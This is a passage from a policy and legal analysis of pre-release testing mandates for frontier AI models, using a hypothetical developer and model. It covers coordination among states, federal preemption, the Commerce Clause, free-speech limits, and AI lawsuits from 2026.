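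Engine replies that rules for the largest developers still affect startups that build on their models. With a testing window, those startups would get Heron later and might pay more for it. But they would not have to run the tests, so this burden is much lighter than the word "patchwork" suggests.

### Three states, one model

Suppose California, New York and Illinois each required 30 days of testing, and Larkfield was ready to give evaluators access to Heron on June 1. If the states tested one after another, testing would take 90 days and Heron could not launch until the end of August. If all three tested at once, Larkfield would wait 30 days. If they recognized each other's results, it would also wait 30 days but go through only one test.

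The table assumes, as before, that each testing team has eight people, that 20 days of testing overlap with work Larkfield would do anyway, and that each further day of delay costs $3 million.

| Arrangement | Wait | Tests | Testers needed | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state after another | 90 days | 3 | 24 | $210 million |
| All three at once | 30 days | 3 | 24 | $30 million |
| One test that all three recognize | 30 days | 1 | 8 | $30 million |

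States would have little reason to insist on testing one after another, but they could end up doing so by accident. Suppose Illinois's evaluator finds a serious flaw on June 20 and Larkfield retrains Heron to remove it. The evaluators in California and New York have spent 20 days testing a version that Larkfield won't release, and both may restart their testing periods. States that test at the same time therefore need a shared rule on which changes require a new test.

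Three separate decisions would also make a delay more likely. If each state had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping Heron, there would be a 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent, chance that at least one did. But the extra tests would make finding a dangerous flaw more likely too. If each evaluator had an independent 50 percent chance of finding it, at least one of the three would do so 87.5 percent of the time. Real evaluators would often use the same methods and miss the same flaws, so the increases in delay risk and in detection would both be smaller.

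The shortage of specialists is the best reason for states to share a test. If each of the three states hired six teams of eight, they would need 144 people, and there may not be that many good specialists. It would make more sense for one team of eight to test Heron and another to test a different developer's model.

With recognition, the risk is that Larkfield would choose the most lenient state. The states could prevent this by deciding among themselves which state runs each test and by requiring every evaluator to pass the same entry test. Each state would also need the full results, because New York officials could hardly accept a decision from California without seeing the evidence.

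### Positions in between

Few people in this debate want to rely permanently on only state rules or only federal ones. The compromises differ mainly in what happens to state rules once Congress acts.

Congress could set a federal minimum that states may exceed. If it required 20 business days of testing, for example, California could add an embedded evaluator or a longer test for models with published weights. Everyone in the country would get some protection, and states could respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But developers would still have to plan around the strictest large state. Critics of the Great American AI Act wanted something closer to a federal minimum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

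State rules could instead stop applying once a federal test exists. Illinois already lets developers meet some of its rules by complying with equivalent federal ones. A testing law could work the same way. For example, California could accept a federal test of Heron if the evaluator had at least 30 days, a version without safeguards and the freedom to publish a summary. This would avoid duplicate tests without leaving a gap, because the state requirement would end only when the federal one was working. It would also require the federal government to be more open, since California can't judge whether a federal test is equivalent while the framework for it remains secret.

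Some proposals would suspend state rules temporarily. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft bill, would have paused certain state duties on developers for three years. The pause covered duties on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health, so a state testing requirement for catastrophic risk would apparently have stayed in force unless it required disclosure. The Great American AI Act would also suspend state laws for three years, but it covers any state law that specifically regulates how companies develop models.

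Bullock's main objection to the draft is that it would block laws states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and the political support stronger. A company that released a model every 120 days would release nine in those three years. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents if they replaced only the state laws on those subjects.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants federal law to displace state law only narrowly. It says government should do the checking at first because a private market for it doesn't yet exist. This would make it less likely that state duties end before anyone is available to carry out the federal ones.

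A further compromise would have states enforce a federal standard. Under the draft Great American AI Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and take enforcement action, including by seeking injunctions. Larkfield would face one set of rules, but several officials could enforce them, which would help if the federal agency neglected enforcement. However, attorneys general could enforce only what the standard requires. The draft doesn't require an outsider to test each model before release, so no state could use it to make Larkfield delay a release for such testing.

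State and federal mandates can work together. Congress could require one test before release, reserve the classified parts for federal staff, let certified state evaluators do the rest, and allow attorneys general to enforce the result. That would use the expertise of both levels of government, and a state could keep its own testing window until the federal one took effect.

### Where the sides stood in late 2026

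Developers have moved towards supporting regulation, though on terms that suit them. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill after opposing similar efforts, and wants a mandatory federal test that couldn't block a release. Microsoft also supports mandatory government testing for the most advanced models. Some employees went further than their companies by backing California's new bills. Large developers have an interest in a single federal rule, particularly one that lets them launch if the tester runs out of time, but that doesn't make their argument about expertise wrong.

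Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create uniform national rules for transparency, audits and reporting. Democrats were divided over the earlier draft, and the party's House AI commission said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

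The sponsors won over some critics by displacing fewer state laws. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the bill's effect on state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

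Some conservatives and free-market groups accepted a limited role for government. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning counts against writing a particular test into a statute, though a legislature could set the length of the testing window and let evaluators choose the tests.

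The White House wanted less regulation by states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold some broadband money from states with rules the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. States were still increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). After Mythos Preview, federal officials became more interested in testing but kept it voluntary.

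The public's view is harder to establish. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). A vote for a member of Congress also doesn't show whether the voter wants California or the federal government to test models.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democratic leaders will then control which bills reach a vote, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks this favours a light law that both sides can accept.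 Smith and her co-authors expect the patchwork to continue but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

The most plausible bargain would give Trump fewer state laws and give Democrats binding federal duties. The two sides would probably find it easier to agree on audits and reports than on a mandatory wait before release, which the administration has so far refused to impose. Both sides could also have more at stake during 2027. If California enacted AB 1, developers would have more reason to want a national rule, and supporters of state action would have more to lose by accepting a weak one.

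## What the Constitution and federal law allow a state to require

No federal statute in force in December 2026, and no ruling that year on a state AI law, prohibits a state from requiring Larkfield to give Heron to an evaluator and wait 30 days. A future act of Congress is the biggest legal threat to such a law. The First Amendment is the least predictable threat, because courts have barely begun to decide whether an AI model is speech.

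### Why an executive order does not displace state law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, in three ways. A federal statute can expressly bar state rules, Congress can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them, or a state rule can conflict with a federal one. The preempting law is normally a statute, a treaty, or a regulation an agency issued under authority from Congress.

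President Trump's order of December 2025 left every state AI law in force, because a president's instructions to his own agencies do not override state law. Many headlines wrongly reported that he had blocked those laws, an error that Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized at the time. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That slightly overstates the limits on agencies, whose valid regulations do override state law. But an agency needs authority from a statute, and Congress has given no agency general power over frontier models. The December order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The commission would have to persuade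 a court that its powers over telephone, broadcasting and internet networks extend to companies that train models.

The order works mainly through lawsuits and money. According to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026), its Justice Department task force is supposed to challenge state AI laws that are "more than minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department has to list them. A mandatory 30-day wait would be an obvious candidate for the list. But being burdensome does not make a law invalid, so the task force would still need a constitutional or statutory argument.

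A state could also challenge the order's threat to withhold broadband money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court required Congress to state the conditions on federal money clearly and relate them to the grant's purpose. The state could argue that Congress never made broadband money depend on AI policy. It might win, but its rural households could wait years for the money during the case.

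Congress came close to blocking state laws in 2025. The proposed ten-year moratorium had shrunk to a five-year compromise before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would have restricted state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, which on any reading would have included a law requiring a testing window. The vote left states with the power they already had. California does not need a waiver like the one it needs for vehicle emissions, because Congress has never barred states from regulating AI models.

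### The line between development and deployment

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the clause exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI systems. A test before release falls almost exactly on the draft's line between development and deployment. The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, displaces fewer state laws, but any federal bill that takes over only part of AI regulation has to draw a line somewhere.

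A developer would argue that the clause blocks the testing window. Heron is tested before it is deployed, so the test cannot be a post-deployment activity. The evaluator examines a version that has no safeguards and that Larkfield will never sell, and a bad result sends Heron back for more training. The draft's sponsors seem to have understood "development" broadly. Representative Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the draft would displace California's law on training data, which only requires developers to publish summaries of that data. If a duty to describe a model's training regulates development, a duty to test the model probably does too.

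A state would reply that its law regulates an offer to the public. Larkfield may train Heron however it likes and keep it indefinitely without having it evaluated. The duty arises only when Larkfield wants to offer Heron to Californians, and "offering" and "distribution" are on the list of things states may still regulate. The word "specifically" also suggests that Congress meant to displace only rules about how companies build models.

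The state's reading is defensible, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from animals too weak to walk, and argued that a rule about sales was not a rule about slaughterhouses. The Court unanimously disagreed, because otherwise a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by rewriting it as a ban on sales. A court could apply the same reasoning to a state that banned the sale of untested models, so the developer would probably win under the June wording.

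The state would have a better chance if it let the first release go ahead. Larkfield gives Heron to three business partners on June 10, which counts as deployment under California's SB 53. A law could require testing from that day and delay only the wider launch, to July 10. If federal law used the word "deployment" in the same way, the whole delay would come after deployment. Evaluators could not prevent the partners from getting access, but it is far easier to withdraw a model from three customers than from millions.

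Rules about a company's own use of a model would be the most vulnerable. AB 1's assessment before internal use and SB 27's delay before a model can help with research both apply during development, and both are specific to AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the boundary between development and deployment among the draft's unresolved questions, but these two rules clearly fall on the development side.

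A state could not avoid such a clause by passing its law first. The draft would have stopped states from "continuing in effect" the laws they already had, so it would have suspended a testing window enacted in 2027 along with SB 53. It would have left in place laws that apply to every business. California's November suit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), may rest on such laws. To the extent that it does, Congress would have to write a much broader clause to stop it. But such suits don't give evaluators access to a model before its release.

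### Effects outside the state

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

The doctrine is strictest about discrimination. A state can almost never favour its own businesses over those of other states. A testing window that applied to every developer above a computation threshold would pass easily, and in California it would burden mostly Californian companies. Rules about who does the testing are a less obvious problem. In *Dean Milk Co. v. City of Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that milk sold in Madison, Wisconsin, had to come from a plant within five miles of the city. If California required that firms based in the state test Heron, the requirement would face the same objection.

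A state law that treats everyone alike must still pass a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower already packed them at a plant just across the border in California and would have had to build another in Arizona for about $200,000. The Court held that a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". It found that Arizona's interest in its reputation did not justify the cost to the grower.

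Suppose the window delays Heron by 10 days and costs Larkfield $30 million, as estimated earlier, and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the country is $100 million. If the damage would be spread evenly, only about $12 million of that benefit is local to California. Larkfield would compare its $30 million cost with the $12 million local benefit and call the burden excessive.

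The state has two good answers. First, a cost to Larkfield is not the same as a burden on interstate commerce, since the doctrine protects the national market, not any particular company's profits. Second, nobody can measure the 0.1 points, and judges are reluctant to overrule a legislature's guess about safety.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) also helps the state. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. They argued that state laws may not have the practical effect of controlling business outside the state. All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic ban on laws with that effect. The farmers also lost under *Pike*, but only by five votes to four, and six justices thought courts should keep the balancing test in some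 form.

If Larkfield delays Heron's launch everywhere because it doesn't want to launch without California, that alone would not make the law invalid after *Ross*. A law that forbade Larkfield to sell Heron to a hospital in Ohio would be much riskier, because it would directly control a sale with no connection to California. The distinction depends partly on whether Larkfield can withhold Heron from California alone. In June, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Sorting customers by state should be easier than sorting them by nationality, but if it weren't, Larkfield could argue that the law in effect controls sales in other states.

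Under the commerce doctrine, California has its strongest territorial claim over what Larkfield's staff do in their San Francisco office. But rules about that work are also the ones Congress seems most likely to preempt, given the draft clause on development.

### Is a model speech?

xAI argues in a suit against Colorado that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* describes AI systems as instruments of free expression that could spread knowledge in ways the printing press never could. The court has not yet ruled on the argument.

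The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled 2–1 that the source code of an encryption program was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does when a computer runs it.

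Heron's weights have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does, because they are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Larkfield could argue that the weights embody its choices about how Heron should answer, and that researchers learn from studying them. A court might well accept some of this and follow *Corley*. The state would then have to show that the testing window serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

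Some tests would meet that standard more easily than others. Breaking into a network is an action, even if the model does it by writing text. Instructions for making a nerve agent are words, but the state's concern is the weapon that someone could make with them. A test of whether Heron changes people's political opinions would be the most open to legal challenge, because a state that blocked a launch over the result would be suppressing persuasion. The state would have to pass strict scrutiny by proving that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is as narrow as possible. An evaluator could still measure persuasion and report it, as long as the result could not block the launch.

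### When a wait becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it, and courts presume it unconstitutional. If Heron is even partly speech, Larkfield will call the testing window a prior restraint.

The Supreme Court has accepted some systems that make speakers wait. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required such a board to decide within a short, fixed period. If the board wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the judge had to rule promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court applied looser requirements to permits for large events in parks, because officials judged applications on grounds such as safety and not on what the speakers would say. The park district had to decide within 28 days and explain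 any refusal.

A 30-day window looks a lot like the park permit if the statute lists the grounds for a stop order and none of those grounds concerns opinions. The timetable for Heron in the earlier example has most of *Freedman*'s safeguards. Larkfield may launch on June 30 if the agency has not acted, the agency must give written reasons for a stop order, and the order lapses unless the state justifies it in court within ten days.

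Without those limits, the law would be hard to defend in court. The majority in *Bernstein* objected to export licensing for encryption because officials had no firm deadline and applicants could not appeal to a court. A rule that made Larkfield wait until the agency was satisfied would have both defects.

The speech claim is strongest for open-weight models, because publishing weights for anyone to study resembles publishing a text more than selling access to a chatbot does. But these are also the models a state has the best safety reason to delay, and it could justify the delay by pointing out that nobody can recall the copies after release.

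### Compelled reports

The First Amendment also limits what a state can make people say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reporting requirements probably failed strict scrutiny because they forced companies to state opinions on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

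On November 9, 2026, the same court drew the line more precisely in a case about climate reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They applied intermediate scrutiny to this duty because those emissions are facts about the business. They applied strict scrutiny to two other duties, and both failed. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which a company can often only estimate. The other was to assess how climate change might affect the business, which required uncertain predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) adds that the ruling decides only whether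 the laws are on hold during the lawsuit, and that either side may ask for a rehearing.

The amount of computation used to train Heron, the number of test runs and the dates of access are facts about Larkfield's own operations. But a published assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate forecast, and SB 53 already requires developers to summarise such assessments. California could argue that a risk assessment differs because it describes a product the company is about to sell, whereas the climate report was not tied to any sale. That argument is reasonable, but nobody knows whether it would win.

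A testing window is less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than a transparency law. Larkfield would have to give an evaluator access, answer factual questions and wait, but it would not have to tell the public its views on catastrophic risk. The November ruling points the same way. The climate-risk law failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them, and testing a dangerous product is a form of direct regulation.

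Another pending case may settle how much California can make developers disclose. xAI is challenging the state's law on training data under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains. California's attorney general says that the law requires only facts that help customers choose a product, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also filed a brief defending transparency laws of this kind. A federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by November 28, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

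A Fifth Amendment claim like this could also affect evaluators, because a trade secret is property and the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's pesticide data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep the data secret. Before Larkfield hands anything over, the state should therefore specify in the statute what the evaluator may publish. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also matter if evaluators are stationed inside the company. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court rejected a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because the owner had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law on embedded evaluators would need to give Larkfield a quick way to contest a demand for records.

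### Export rules, foreign policy and classified tests

An executive order cannot override California's law, but an export control can, because it rests on a statute. Suppose California assigns Larkfield a team that includes a British biologist, and the Commerce Department then requires a licence before any foreigner can use Heron, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Larkfield could not obey both governments, so the federal rule would prevail. The state could avoid this conflict by promising to replace the biologist or to pause the time limit while Larkfield applied for a licence.

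The voluntary federal framework does not create the same conflict. A developer is supposed to limit who can access its model during the 30-day federal period. If a state evaluator also needed access, Larkfield could comply with state law by asking the federal government for an exception or leaving the voluntary programme. The administration could complain that state law was discouraging cooperation, but it would have no statute to cite.

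Foreign affairs are the main exception to the rule that presidential policy does not displace state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries. If a president agreed with China on how each country would test its frontier models, a conflicting state test would be vulnerable. A general wish to win a race with China would be much weaker grounds for displacing state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let a president's memorandum override Texas law, even though the memorandum was meant to carry out an international court's judgment.

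States also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. California could not delay the National Security Agency's use of Heron or demand the results of a classified test. A statute should expressly exempt federal use. The exemption would not reduce safety, because the state could not have restricted that use anyway.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado's 2024 law required developers of certain high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, making six constitutional claims. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a Commerce Clause claim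 that objected to the law's effect on companies outside Colorado.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue that the December order or any other federal policy preempted the law. The equal protection argument would not work against a state requirement to test whether models give instructions for making nerve agents.

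The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that both sides asked for the pause on the Colorado law and that the judge made no finding on the constitutional claims, so reports that a court had halted the law can mislead. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until the state has finished its implementing rules.

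The legislature then voted to replace the law, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new version on May 14, according to LawFuel. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says that the rewrite removed many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The case was still on hold in mid-November. It has set no precedent, although pressure from the lawsuit may have helped to narrow the law.

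xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company sued in late July, nearly three months after the state enacted the ban and days before it took effect. On September 4 the judge refused to block it, mainly because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, and the company appealed the same day. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge thought that the public interest weighed heavily on the state's side. A developer facing a 30-day wait could show more immediate harm, since it would lose sales that no later judgment against the state would be likely to repay.

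### Design choices that lower the risk

A legislature can reduce most of these risks when it drafts the law, usually by giving up some of the protection it wanted.

| Design choice | Legal problem it reduces | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Let a few partners have the model first, and delay only the wider launch | A federal clause on "development" | The chance to stop the first, limited release |
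| Apply the wait to offers made to people in the state | Control of sales elsewhere | Certain protection against a launch in other states |
| Accept any evaluator who passes the state's test, wherever the firm is based | Discrimination against interstate commerce | Work reserved for local firms |
| Let the launch proceed after 30 days unless the agency acts | Prior restraint | Protection when the agency is overloaded |
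| Base stop orders on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Regulation of ideas | Power to stop a manipulative model |
| Ask for access and facts, and keep sensitive findings confidential | Compelled speech and trade secrets | Some public knowledge of the risks |
| Accept an equivalent federal test | Conflict with federal law | Some control over how the test is done |

The second and fourth choices are almost always worth making. The first is worth its drawbacks mainly if Congress seems likely to pass a clause like the one in the June draft. For open weights, its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, because one of the first partners could copy the files.

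The legislature should also write the testing duty so that it can stand alone. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit asked the trial judge to decide whether California's emissions law can survive without the part that probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster warns that if it cannot, the state will probably also lose the valid parts for now. A statute on frontier models could put the 30-day wait, the evaluator's access and the public reports in separate sections, and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down another. Larkfield might then win its case over a published risk forecast and still have to give Heron to the evaluator on June 1.
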